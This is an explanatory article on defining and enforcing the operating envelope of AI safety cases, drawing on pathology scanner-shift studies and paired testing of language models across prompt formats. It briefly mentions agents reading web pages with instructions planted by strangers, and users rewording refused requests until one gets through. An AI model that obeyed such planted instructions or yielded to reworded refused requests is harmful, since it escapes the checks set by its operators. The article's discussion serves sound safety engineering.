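# Defining and enforcing the range of inputs for which an AI safety case holds

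## Safety cases, operating envelopes and shifted inputs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and cars, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have started to write them too. The evidence never covers everything that could happen, so a safety case is meant to hold only for certain inputs and conditions of use, which are called the system's operating envelope. Outside the envelope, the safety case doesn't show whether the system is safe. Defining the envelope means stating where the evidence applies, and enforcing it means keeping the system from operating as normal anywhere else.

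Medical imaging researchers have studied the problem closely, because they can keep the patient the same and change only the machine. Some lung cancers carry a mutation in a gene called EGFR, which makes them treatable with particular drugs. Lunit, a company in Seoul, built a model that predicts the mutation from a digital image of a stained tissue slide, so that hospitals can send the patients most likely to have it for genetic testing first. Park, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Predicts EGFR Mutation Status from Histology Images*, scanned 101 specimens with both a Philips and a Roche scanner and ran the model on both sets of images. The predictions agreed for 91.1% of the specimens. For the other nine, the model predicted a mutation from one scanner's image but not from the other's, so one of the two predictions must be wrong, and the difference cannot come from the patient.

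An acquisition shift is a change in how an input is captured or formatted that leaves its content the same. Such shifts often do little harm. In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025), three scanners imaged the same prostate slides, and most slides received the same cancer grade on all three. When the grades differed, it was mostly by one step, such as grade 2 instead of grade 3. Because some grades did differ, a hospital that buys a new scanner has to check whether the old test results still apply to its own model and task.

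### What a safety case contains

Many later writers reuse the definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case*, a glossary entry that reproduces the ministry's Defence Standard 00-56. It defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A document that called a system safe without naming a use and an environment would therefore not meet the standard.

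The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which sets out a way to draw safety arguments as diagrams, uses nearly the same wording. It describes an argument as a connected series of claims, each resting on smaller claims or, at the lowest level, on evidence. The table applies this structure to an invented safety case for the lung-cancer model.

| Part | What it is | Example |
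|---|---|---|
| Claim | The statement that the case has to establish | At this hospital, the model is safe enough to decide who goes first for genetic testing |
| Context | The meaning of the terms, and the conditions in which the claim applies | Surgical specimens of one type of lung cancer; one Philips scanner; one fixed cutoff; every patient gets the genetic test in the end |
| Argument | The smaller claims that together support the main one | The model misses few mutations; a missed mutation delays the test by days at most |
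| Evidence | The reports and results under the smallest claims | Test results for this scanner and specimen type; records of waiting times |

Adelard, a safety consultancy that sells software for building such arguments, also distinguishes assumptions, which are supporting statements that the argument uses without justifying them. In the example, one assumption might be that the share of patients with the mutation stays about the same as during testing.

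How far a doctor can trust a negative result depends on how common the mutation is among the patients tested. Park and colleagues calculated this for a cutoff that catches 90% of mutations. Where 22.7% of patients have the mutation, as in their main test set, 96.2% of negative results are correct. Where half of patients have it, as the researchers assumed for Asian populations, 88.0% are correct. The share of negative results that are wrong rises from roughly one in 26 to one in eight, even though the model and cutoff are the same and no single image looks unusual. An operating envelope therefore has to include conditions of use, such as who the patients are, that nobody could check by inspecting one input.

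Someone must also put the limits into practice. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) deals with projects that go ahead under "caveats" because some safety information is missing. It says the responsible official should consider how to tell the people who need to know about the limits and how to enforce them. The official should also consider whether a limit creates hazards of its own and whether several limits might interact badly. In the hospital, for example, if staff may not use the model on images from the second scanner, those patients join a slower queue.

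Safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). For AI, the argument is likewise restricted to showing that a system is safe "within a particular training or deployment context", as the UK AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* puts it.

### The operating envelope and its origin in driving

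In automated driving, the "given operating environment" has its own specification, the operational design domain (ODD). The term comes from J3016, a standard of the engineering society SAE International. Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment* summarizes an ODD as the set of operating conditions in which a vehicle or driving feature "is specifically designed to function". These include restrictions on weather, place, time of day and the type of road or traffic.

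Hawkins, who writes guidance for engineers at the University of York, traces the limits to two causes. Sometimes the vehicle cannot form a good enough picture of its surroundings, for example when low sun shines into a camera. Sometimes it perceives the road well enough but cannot act reliably, because ice has lengthened its stopping distance. Developers then have to show three things:

- the vehicle drives safely while the declared conditions hold;
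- it detects when they stop holding;
- it then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimal risk.

If developers cannot show enough safety inside the declared conditions, Hawkins advises restricting the conditions further. Developers therefore revise the ODD as evidence comes in. The ODD is also a weak point because testers use it to decide what to test. If it omits a condition that matters, the tests may omit it too, in which case the hazard is discovered on the road.

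An operating envelope, as used here, differs slightly from an ODD. The SAE defines an ODD by what the designers intended, while the envelope is the range of inputs for which the safety case is claimed to hold. That range should be no wider than the evidence supports, whatever the designers intended. The envelope and the ODD coincide when the developers have tested everything they designed for.

### How a new scanner changes a prediction

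Scanners differ in ways that pathologists mostly ignore. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, list the usual differences: optics affect sharpness, light sources affect contrast, and each maker's software compresses and processes the image differently. A model computes its output from the pixel values, so all of these differences can affect the output.

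Software that makes predictions from pathology slides usually relies on a foundation model, a large model that developers train once on broad data and then reuse for many tasks. Chatbots use foundation models for language, and pathology has its own. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) describe how developers typically use them. Software cuts the slide image into small square tiles. The foundation model, whose internal settings stay fixed, turns each tile into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the tile's content. In the models they examined, each embedding has between 512 and 2,560 numbers. A much smaller model, trained for one task such as predicting a mutation, then combines the embeddings into a single probability.

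Ideally, two images of the same tissue would have almost the same embedding. When Carloni and colleagues plotted the embeddings of whole slides, those from most of the foundation models they examined were grouped by scanner, and different scans of one specimen were far apart. The small model at the end then receives different numbers for the same tissue, so the probability it outputs can change.

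Whether anyone notices depends on the measure, which is usually the AUC, or AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose that on scanner A a model gives 0.70 and 0.55 to two patients with the mutation, and 0.40 and 0.20 to two without it. On scanner B every score is 0.10 lower. Both patients with the mutation still score above both without it, so the AUC is 1 on either scanner. But if the hospital acts on scores above 0.5, it will miss the patient whose score fell from 0.55 to 0.45 on scanner B.

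The change there was in probability calibration, the agreement between a model's predicted probabilities and how often the predicted events occur. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 70% probability of having the mutation, about 70% of them have it. The model's average probability must therefore match the overall share of patients with the mutation, which is the same for both scanners because the patients are the same. If the averages differ, the model is miscalibrated on at least one of the scanners, and AUC will not show it. Thiringer and colleagues found this pattern in real breast-cancer slides, with AUC largely steady across five scanners while the probabilities shifted.

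### Unfamiliar, outside the envelope, or wrong

People tend to confuse three questions about an unusual input: whether it is unlike the training data, whether it is outside the declared envelope, and whether the model will handle it wrongly. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the data on which a model or detector was built, so the term properly applies only to the first question. Comparing the input with that data can answer it. Answering the second question requires only the declared conditions and the facts about the input. Answering the third requires knowing the correct output, which is usually what the user wanted from the model.

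The lung-cancer study shows how familiarity and the envelope can part ways. Its training data include 2,000 slides from a scanner by KFBIO, a make with a strong presence in China, yet none of the three test sets contains a slide from that scanner. Such images are familiar to the model, but a safety case that relied on these tests would have to leave them out. The Hamamatsu scanner is in the opposite position. It does not appear among the listed training scanners, but 323 test images came from it, and a safety case could cover it on the strength of those results. (The scanner is unknown for 1,730 of the training slides, so some Hamamatsu images may be among them.)

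Unfamiliar inputs can also produce correct outputs. In the study's external test set, the AUC was 0.873 and 0.896 on two scanner models missing from the training list, and 0.826 and 0.853 on two that were on it. Because the patients differed from scanner to scanner, these figures show only that an unfamiliar scanner did not ruin the predictions, not that new scanners are better. *Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection* provides a cleaner comparison, for a colorectal cancer tool. The same slides were scanned on two scanners, and the AUC was 0.88 on both. The tool had also done well on scanners from outside its training data.

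How well a classifier handles shifted inputs depends heavily on the model it uses. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* describes an experiment on sarcomas, a group of rarer cancers, in which researchers trained classifiers on images from one make of scanner and tested them on images from another. The inputs were equally new to every classifier, but accuracy fell noticeably with three of the foundation models (Virchow, CONCH-v1.5 and PRISM) and with ResNet50, an older image model included for comparison. It stayed high with two other foundation models, TITAN and UNI-v2.

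A system can be well inside its operating envelope and still be wrong. At the cutoff that Park and colleagues used for their main test set, the model misses 10% of mutations and wrongly flags about 27% of patients who have none. Every image in that set came from scanners made by one company, whose scanners also produced most of the training data. Such errors can be acceptable if the safety case accounts for their rates and the model is used in a way that allows for them, for instance with a genetic test to follow. Conversely, if a hospital's safety case covers only its Philips scanner, every Roche image is outside the envelope, even though the model would give the same prediction as it would from a Philips image for about nine patients in ten. Enforcing the envelope means giving up those usable predictions, because nobody can tell at the time which ones they are.

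### Why general-purpose models make this harder

A slide-reading model takes a narrow range of inputs. They come from a device the hospital can identify, and only a few manufacturers matter. A general-purpose model accepts almost any text or image and usually returns a fluent answer, even if nobody tested it on similar inputs. Text also has acquisition shifts, because a customer may type a question, dictate it to speech-recognition software, paste it from a scanned letter or run it through a translation program. There is no list of makes and models to check these against. Comparing inputs with the training data doesn't help much either, because those data are enormous and developers rarely publish them in full.

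The AI Security Institute names design domains among the structured methods for AI safety cases, though it was unsure how much structure suits the field. Part of the difficulty is that users choose the inputs. Laboratory staff follow a protocol, and a scanner's inputs involve no attempt to get around a restriction, but a user typing requests can stray from the declared use by accident or deliberately reword a refused request until some version gets through. The mix of inputs during testing is therefore a poor guide to the mix in service.

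Agents take in a still wider range of inputs. An agent is a system in which a model works through a task in steps, such as searching the web, opening files or running other programs, and the result of each step becomes part of the next input. The user's opening request may lie inside the envelope while the tenth step brings in a web page that nobody anticipated, perhaps containing instructions planted by a stranger. A check on the opening message alone would miss that page. Hawkins's requirement that a vehicle detect when its conditions stop holding therefore applies at every step that brings in new material, and the envelope has to describe web pages, files and program outputs as well as what users write.

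## Measuring what a change of scanner does to a model

An operating envelope could list any number of conditions, but most would make no difference to the model, so someone has to find the ones that do. A laboratory can test whether a change of scanner matters by running the same glass slides through several machines.

### What differs between two scanners

*Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology* (Sultana, Condorovici and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail how optics, colour and compression affect an image. A lens with a higher numerical aperture resolves finer texture but keeps a thinner layer of tissue in focus. A scanner's colours depend partly on its white-balance software, so the same stain can look different on two scanners. Researchers lose further detail when they convert small patches from a manufacturer's proprietary format to JPEG.

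Even a scanner's labelled magnification is only approximate. *Enhancing liver fibrosis measurement* lists pixel sizes of 0.4533 micrometres for a Hamamatsu, 0.4954 for an Aperio and 0.5000 for a Leica, all at a nominal 20×. A cell nucleus 10 micrometres wide therefore covers about 22 pixels on the Hamamatsu and 20 on the Leica. This 10% difference matters if a model relies on nuclear size in pixels.

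Many datasets lack the records needed to trace such effects. Of the 28 cervical datasets that Sultana and colleagues examined, 16 had no reported scanning mode and 17 had no reported file format.

### Why the slides have to be the same

If a model does worse at hospital B than at hospital A and the two use different scanners, the scanner may be the cause, but so may thicker sections, longer staining or sicker patients at hospital B. Imaging the same slides on both scanners keeps the tissue, stain and correct diagnosis identical, so any difference in the output arose during digitization. This is a paired test, which compares outputs item by item for the same content under two conditions. It needs fewer slides than a comparison of two hospitals because the differences between patients, which are usually much larger than those between scanners, cancel out.

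Thiringer and colleagues ran this design with 384 breast-cancer slides, one per patient, all from one hospital in Stockholm. They scanned every slide on five machines: two Grundium models (one limited to 20× magnification), a Philips, and two units of the same Hamamatsu model. The Hamamatsu pair was the control. If outputs had differed as much between those two units as between makes, the make could not have explained the differences.

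The team compared 14 feature extractors, the models that turn image tiles into embeddings. Thirteen were pathology models, and the other was a ResNet trained only on everyday photographs. The researchers resampled all tiles to the same physical resolution, so differences in pixel size explain little of the results. For the Stockholm slides, they also left out the usual filter for blurred tiles, because the amount of tissue it discarded from some slides depended on the scanner. A hospital whose software uses such a filter may therefore see a further scanner effect that this experiment did not measure.

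### What happened to the embeddings

Thiringer and colleagues averaged the tile embeddings of each slide into a single slide embedding and then took five measurements:

- The cosine distance between two scans of the same slide. For embeddings *a* and *b* it is 1 − (*a*·*b*)/(|*a*||*b*|), which is zero when they point in the same direction.
- The match rate, which is how often the closest embedding on another scanner belongs to the same slide.
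- The Mantel correlation, which compares the table of distances between all patients on one scanner with the same table on another.
- The average distance from each patient to all the others on the same scanner.
- The share of a patient's nearest neighbours that stay the same on all five scanners.

Between the 20× Grundium and Philips scanners, the extractor CONCHv1.5 matched 81.8% of slides to themselves, while Phikon-v2 matched 25.8%. Between the two Hamamatsu scanners, every extractor matched nearly all slides to themselves.

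ResNet's results show why a small cosine distance between scanners isn't enough to establish that a model is robust. ResNet had the smallest distances, but it also placed all the patients close together, so any two slides had similar embeddings whether or not they showed the same tissue. It came near the bottom on the match rate and the Mantel correlation. CONCH and CONCHv1.5, which were trained on images paired with text, did well on all of these measures.

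Newer and larger models were not reliably better. Virchow2 was trained on 3.1 million slides and its predecessor Virchow on 1.5 million, yet Virchow2 was about as sensitive to the scanner, or more so. UNI2-h did not consistently beat UNI, and H-Optimus-1 did not consistently beat H-Optimus-0. CTransPath, a much smaller model from 2022, did better than four of these models in several comparisons. H0-mini, which was distilled from H-Optimus-0 with robustness in mind, often did better than the larger original. The researchers suspect that varied training data helped the two CONCH models, but their experiment could not separate its effect from that of training with text.

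### What happened to the predictions

To find out whether any of this affected predictions, the team trained small models on TCGA-BRCA, a public collection of breast-cancer slides from many hospitals, and tested them on the Stockholm slides. The five tasks were to predict the status of each of three receptors that guide treatment (ER, PR and HER2), to tell grade 1 tumours from grade 3, and to sort tumours into all three grades. They trained each model ten times on different random splits, which gave 50 results per extractor and task.

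Changing the scanner had little effect on AUC. The main exception was grading, where most extractors had consistently lower AUC on images from the 20× Grundium. The extractors most robust to a change of scanner did not have the highest AUC, so a developer who chose by AUC alone would not have chosen them.

Agreement between scanners, measured with Fleiss' kappa, varied much more. Kappa is 1 when all five scans of each patient lead to the same classification and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. It ranged from about 0.4, for Phikon-v2 on HER2, to 0.85, for CONCHv1.5 on ER. If a model called half of the patients positive on each scanner, two scanners would disagree on about 30% of patients at a kappa of 0.4, and on about 7 or 8% at 0.85.

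The team then plotted each slide's predicted probability on one scanner against its probability on another. If the scanner made no difference, every point would lie on the diagonal. For most pairs of scanners the points fell systematically to one side of it, while for the two Hamamatsu units they stayed almost on the line. H0-mini's probabilities also shifted clearly, so stable embeddings like its own do not guarantee stable probabilities. The study presents the shifts as curves without a summary figure, so readers can see that shifts are common across models and scanners but not how large a typical one is. The plots also do not show which scanner's probabilities are closer to the truth.

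### How a stable AUC hides a shift

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same while decisions change. Suppose a laboratory scans four patients' slides on scanners A and B, and the model scores each slide for the probability of a high-grade tumour. Every score is 0.15 higher on scanner B.

| Patient | High-grade tumour? | Score on scanner A | Score on scanner B |
|---|---|---|---|
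| 1 | No | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 2 | No | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The AUC is 1 on both scanners. But with a cutoff of 0.5, the model flags patients 3 and 4 on scanner A, and patients 2, 3 and 4 on scanner B. The false alarm rate rises from 0 to 50%. The average score rises from 0.50 to 0.65, although half of the patients have the disease.

Pooling the scores from the two scanners doesn't reveal the shift here either. The lowest score of a patient with a high-grade tumour is 0.60 and the highest score of a patient without one is 0.55, so the AUC for all eight scans is still 1. The shift is visible in the difference between each patient's two scores.

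The harm a shift does depends on where the scores lie. A rise of 0.15 changes the decision only for patients who scored between 0.35 and 0.50 on scanner A. A hospital where nearly every score is close to 0 or 1 might not notice, while one with many borderline cases would send a good number of people for needless tests. The same model and pair of scanners can therefore be acceptable at one hospital and not at another.

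Real shifts are also less uniform than this one. Some specimens' scores rise while others fall, and a new cutoff can compensate only for a shift they have in common. Carloni and colleagues measured the overall variation on 224 test specimens with six scanners by dividing the spread of each specimen's scores by their average size. The result was between 0.32 and 0.45 across five foundation models. It was between 0.12 and 0.17 when they compared 40× and 20× magnification instead, so for this task changing the scanner mattered roughly three times as much as changing the magnification. A score of zero means a probability of one half, so a few specimens with average scores near zero can inflate these results.

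### When the whole hospital changes

When a model moves to another hospital, the scanner changes, but so do the stains, the way tissue is cut and the patients. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PathoROB, a public benchmark for such moves, and the *Nature Communications* version followed in June 2026. PathoROB has four datasets covering 28 types of tissue from 34 medical centres. None of the 20 foundation models tested was fully robust. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of the team work, the hospital could be identified from the models' embeddings with 88 to 98% accuracy. In one case a model classified a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence, because the patch came from a hospital that the model had associated with healthy tissue.

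PathoROB's main measure, the robustness index, looks at which embeddings lie close together. For each patch, take its *k* nearest neighbours and count two kinds: those with the same tissue type from a different hospital, and those with a different tissue type from the same hospital. Ignore the rest. The index is the number of neighbours that share only the tissue type, divided by the total of both kinds, added up over all patches. Suppose a tumour patch from hospital A has 11 neighbours: eight tumour patches from A, two tumour patches from B and one normal patch from A. The eight drop out, and the patch contributes two to the numerator and three to the denominator. An index above 0.5 means that, where the two compete, tissue type counts for more than the hospital. (An earlier version, in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), put that dividing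 line at 1, so figures from the two versions are not comparable.)

*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) recalculated the index for 20 models on PathoROB's Camelyon dataset, which contains tumour and normal tissue. Nine models scored above 0.5. The best, GenBio-PathFM, scored 0.842, and the worst, Phikon, scored 0.009. Yet for all 20 models, a simple classifier using the nearest embeddings told tumour from normal tissue with at least 92% accuracy. Good accuracy on familiar hospitals is therefore almost no guide to whether a model has also organised its embeddings by hospital.

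Grisi and colleagues also found that the index leaves out any patch with no neighbours of either kind. On Camelyon, this excluded between 54 and 90% of patches, depending on the model, so two models' scores could describe largely different patches. Their alternative searches further out until it finds several neighbours of each kind, then compares the distances, which gives every patch a score. The two methods rank the models in much the same order, but the new one also shows how many patches the hospital dominates. That share was 9% even for GenBio-PathFM and 99% for the worst model, Hibou-L.

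PathoROB and the Stockholm experiment disagree about whether larger models are more robust. BIFOLD reports that larger models with more varied training data did best, along with those trained on both images and text. Virchow2 came near the top in the Camelyon figures but near the bottom in most of Thiringer and colleagues' embedding measurements. Both results can be right, because the studies varied different things. PathoROB tests whether a model still groups samples by broad tissue type across hospitals, while the Stockholm experiment changes only the scanner and tests whether individual breast cancer patients keep their positions in the model's embeddings. CONCHv1.5 and H0-mini did well in both studies, and Phikon-v2 did badly in both. A hospital that is only replacing its scanner should give more weight to the Stockholm results.

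### Near-perfect at home

The largest falls in performance come from an audit of blood-cell images. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) trained a simple classifier on each of 15 encoders (feature extractors) to recognise five types of white blood cell. They used one public dataset for training and three others for testing. They measured performance by macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cells and false labels and gives each cell type equal weight. A perfect score is 1.

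On held-out images from the home dataset, the encoders scored between 0.98 and 0.997. On the other datasets, the paper reports that scores fell by 34 to 72%, though its figures for individual pairs of encoder and dataset give falls of 29 to 75%. DinoBloom-L, an encoder specialised for blood cells, ranked first on the home dataset but tenth of 15 on a dataset from Munich. The smaller DinoBloom-B labelled 57% of the Munich lymphocytes as neutrophils and only 16% correctly.

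The classifiers' confidence also stayed high. Sharma and Tapadiva measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. It was 0.004 on home data and averaged 0.35 on data from elsewhere. A gap of 0.35 could mean 90% confidence in answers that are right 55% of the time. Recalibrating on more home data barely helped, because the error there was already almost zero.

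Nobody can tell from these data how much of the fall is due to the scanner, because the four datasets differ in device, stain, preparation, laboratory and patients all at once. One of them came from a smartphone attached to a microscope. Whatever caused the fall, the audit establishes that a safety case cannot assume a score from one dataset applies to another.

### Which designs isolate the scanner

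Other researchers have built datasets that separate the causes more finely. Lunit's *SCORPION* (2025) contains 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five scanners, with the images aligned so that researchers can compare the same small patch, which Thiringer and colleagues could not do. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* used neighbouring sections from one tumour of each of 14 types. Thirty British hospitals stained the sections, and the researchers scanned them on three machines, so they could vary the stain and the scanner separately. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*, by Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), used two sections of each bowel tumour. One was processed entirely in the UK, and a Norwegian laboratory stained the other and scanned it on five devices.

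| Study | What stays the same | What varies | Isolates the scanner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiringer and colleagues | The slide | Scanner | Yes |
| *SCORPION* | The slide, patch by patch | Scanner | Yes |
| *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* | The tumour | Stain and scanner, separately | Yes, for sections with the same stain |
| Henriksen and colleagues | The tumour | Laboratory and scanner | Only among the Norwegian scans |
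| Kömen and colleagues | The tissue types compared | Hospital, including patients, stain and scanner | No |
| Sharma and Tapadiva | The five cell types | Nearly everything else | No |

The mixed designs are still useful because they measure the total effect of moving a model to a new hospital, where all these changes happen at once. Only the paired designs show which conditions a hospital should write in the envelope, since no one can check an arriving slide against a condition like "the Munich dataset".

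Henriksen and colleagues' results also show that a foundation model's consistency depends a lot on the task. With ordinary training, models that predicted survival from Hibou-L's embeddings gave the same classification for two images of a patient's tumour only about 75% of the time, the worst of eight foundation models. When the task was to predict spread to the lymph nodes, Hibou-L was about as consistent as the best. UNI's consistency was good for survival and poor for lymph nodes. A published ranking can therefore help a developer choose which models to try, but the finished system still needs its own test.

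Testing only whether the embeddings reveal the scanner is not enough, because they nearly always do. In the same study, a simple classifier identified the scanner from the embeddings with at least 98.6% accuracy for all eight models, including those with fairly consistent predictions. Sharma and Tapadiva found that how easily a classifier could identify the source dataset bore no relation to how far an encoder's score fell. Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, likewise traced failures across 17 brain-imaging datasets to something other than the models' ability to tell the datasets apart. An embedding can contain information about the scanner that doesn't affect the final prediction. If the envelope restricted every condition detectable in the embeddings, it would exclude a great many images that the model handles well.

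### From measurements to the envelope

These experiments suggest a procedure that a hospital or developer can follow for its own system:

1. Fix the model version, the task and the cutoff, and collect slides that represent the intended patients, with enough borderline cases among them.
2. Change one condition, such as the scanner, and keep everything else. Scan some slides twice on the same machine to learn how much outputs vary anyway.
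3. Compare the outputs slide by slide, recording the average difference, the scatter and the number of decisions that change.
4. Using the correct diagnoses, work out accuracy, missed cases and calibration separately for each scanner.
5. Add the condition to the envelope if the differences exceed what the safety case can tolerate. Set that limit before looking at the results.

To add the scanner to the envelope, the developers list the scanner models on which the system met the limit. They leave out the others unless they first remove the scanner's effect and repeat the test. The same steps apply to language models, with typed and dictated versions of a question in place of two scans.

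Simulated changes are a poor substitute for real ones in step 2. When Sharma and Tapadiva recoloured blood-cell images to imitate different stains, DinoBloom's results hardly changed, but the model did badly on real images from another laboratory. If its developers had relied on the simulation, they would have left the stain and the scanner out of the envelope.

Changing one condition at a time can also miss problems that arise only from a combination of conditions. For instance, a scanner might cause trouble only with pale stains, which a test on one laboratory's slides would not reveal. The 30-hospital sarcoma set can reveal such problems because it includes every scanner with every laboratory's stain. Testing all combinations soon becomes expensive, so developers have to choose the ones they expect to encounter.

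A condition that passes can stay off the list, but how much a pass shows depends on the number of slides tested. If no decision changes among *n* slides, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate of changed decisions is about 3/*n*. That is 3% for 101 slides and 0.8% for 384. A hospital that reads 20,000 slides a year and needs fewer than 100 changed decisions would have to test about 600 slides and find no changed decisions.

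## Running paired tests on language models

For a language model, the equivalent of the scanner is everything that processes a request before it reaches the model, including the software that combines the request with instructions and earlier messages. Developers can run paired tests on this processing too.

### Which conditions to test

Most of the conditions in the table apply to any language model. The system prompt is the standing instructions an operator places before the user's messages. Tools are outside functions, such as a search engine, that the model can call.

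| Condition | A change that keeps the meaning | A change that alters the task |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt format | Plain text becomes labelled fields | An open question becomes multiple choice |
| Language and dialect | A faithful translation | A translation that swaps in a local law |
| Spelling | A typing error with only one possible reading | A typing error that changes an amount |
| Document conversion | Software reads a scanned letter correctly | The software drops a row from a table |
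| Context length | Irrelevant text surrounds the request | The added text contains new facts |
| Position in a conversation | The question comes tenth instead of first | Earlier messages change what "it" refers to |
| System prompt | The same rules in other words | A new rule |
| Tool set | A tool gets a new name | A tool that the task needs is missing |
| Surrounding software | Another program passes on the whole request | The program passes on only part of it |

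Only the changes in the middle column are acquisition shifts. The correct answer stays the same under these changes, so a model that goes from right to wrong does so because of the condition or by chance. After a change in the last column, the correct answer may be different, and testers have to work it out again.

Each pair of texts has to be checked, because translating or converting a text can change its meaning. This problem doesn't arise with a glass slide, which is the same on every scanner. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran an automated check on 3,355 prompts, most of them partly translated, and discarded 270 because the original intent had been lost.

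### Counting the answers that change

Suppose a developer gives a model the same 1,000 requests twice, first as plain text and then as labelled fields. The model gets 50 requests wrong in each format, including 20 that it gets wrong in both.

| | Right as labelled fields | Wrong as labelled fields |
|---|---|---|
| **Right as plain text** | 920 | 30 |
| **Wrong as plain text** | 30 | 20 |

Accuracy is 95% in both formats, but 30 answers change from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. A developer who compared only the two accuracies would miss these changes. They matter if the errors differ in kind, for example if the new errors involve medicine doses and the ones that disappear involve opening hours.

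To find out whether one format is more accurate, statisticians use McNemar's test, which looks only at the requests that the model got right in one format and wrong in the other. If the formats are equally good, each of these requests is equally likely to favor either one, so a 30–30 split gives no sign of a difference. Small tests are often inconclusive. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), Claude Opus 5 solved 28 of the solvable problems and Opus 4.8 solved 24. Opus 5 solved six problems that Opus 4.8 missed, and missed two that Opus 4.8 solved. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur 29% of the time, so the lead could easily be luck.

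### Separating the condition from chance

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Some of the 60 changes would therefore have happened even if the format had stayed the same. Developers can set the "temperature" to 0, which makes the model pick the most likely word each time, but *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) reports that the output of models reached through cloud services still varied from run to run.

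How much answers vary between identical runs depends on the model. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked 12 models the same 226 questions about satellite images three times. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on some tries and wrong on others for 13 questions, or 6%. GPT-6 Luna was inconsistent in this way on 100 questions, or 44%, so the difference between two runs of an identical prompt could easily be mistaken for a strong effect of format. Models with similar scores on a single run can also differ in how consistent they are. In the engineering test, the margins of error for GPT-6 Astra's and GPT-6 Sol's first-run scores overlapped, but Astra solved all 25 problems in one set in all three runs, while Sol solved only 16 of them every time.

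A developer can subtract the effect of chance by running each format at least twice. Let *p* be the probability that the model answers a given request correctly when it is written as plain text, and *q* the probability when it is written as labelled fields. Two plain-text runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two labelled runs with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). A plain-text run and a labelled run disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the average of the first two probabilities from the third leaves (*p* − *q*)², which is zero only if the format doesn't change the probability of a correct answer to that request.

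In the example, the results of 60 requests change between formats. If an average of 45 change when the developer reruns the same format, the format accounts for the other 15. That could mean the format completely determines the result for 15 requests, or that it shifts the chance of a right answer by 50 percentage points for all 60, since 60 × 0.5² is also 15. The developer would need to run each request more times to distinguish these cases.

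The two conditions should also run at the same time, because a provider may not always supply the same model. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) discarded 2,000 answers that were meant to come from Gemini 3 Pro but came from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Google, measures how consistently models get easy tasks right. A typical task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 prompts in families of four close variants. Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96 to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4%.

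Much of that fall would occur even if the choice of variant made no difference. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes errors at random gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The variants also go beyond acquisition shifts. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they can change the objects or the layout as well as the wording. The exam therefore measures reliability on a kind of task, and a developer who wants to measure the effect of wording alone needs a separate paired test.

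The failure rates would probably be lower on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The stricter score is still the relevant one for an automated process that repeats a task all day unchecked.

### Prompt format

The largest reported effects of prompt format come from older models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recounts an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which small changes, such as spacing, moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. For GPT-3.5, the largest spread on any task was 56 points, but the median was 6.4. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes another early comparison, which tested plain text and three structured formats on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. No format was always best, and GPT-4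 was less sensitive to format but still affected by it. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) still found shifts of 30 points from changing only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt.

Part of the effect comes from the scoring. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) describes a test of four models on seven tasks with five "wrappers", which are instructions about how to lay out the answer. Across 140,000 answers, sensitivity to the wrapper differed sharply between models, and accuracy fell mostly where the scoring program could not read the answer. Whether that counts as an error depends on how the model is used, because a person can read a correct answer in the wrong layout but a program that needs a particular field cannot.

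*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) tested eight models on an 18-item opinion questionnaire, ten times in its published wording and ten times in paraphrase. The models' average scores differed by only 0.15 scale points between the two versions. But an average can stay the same while individual answers change, as with the 60 requests above.

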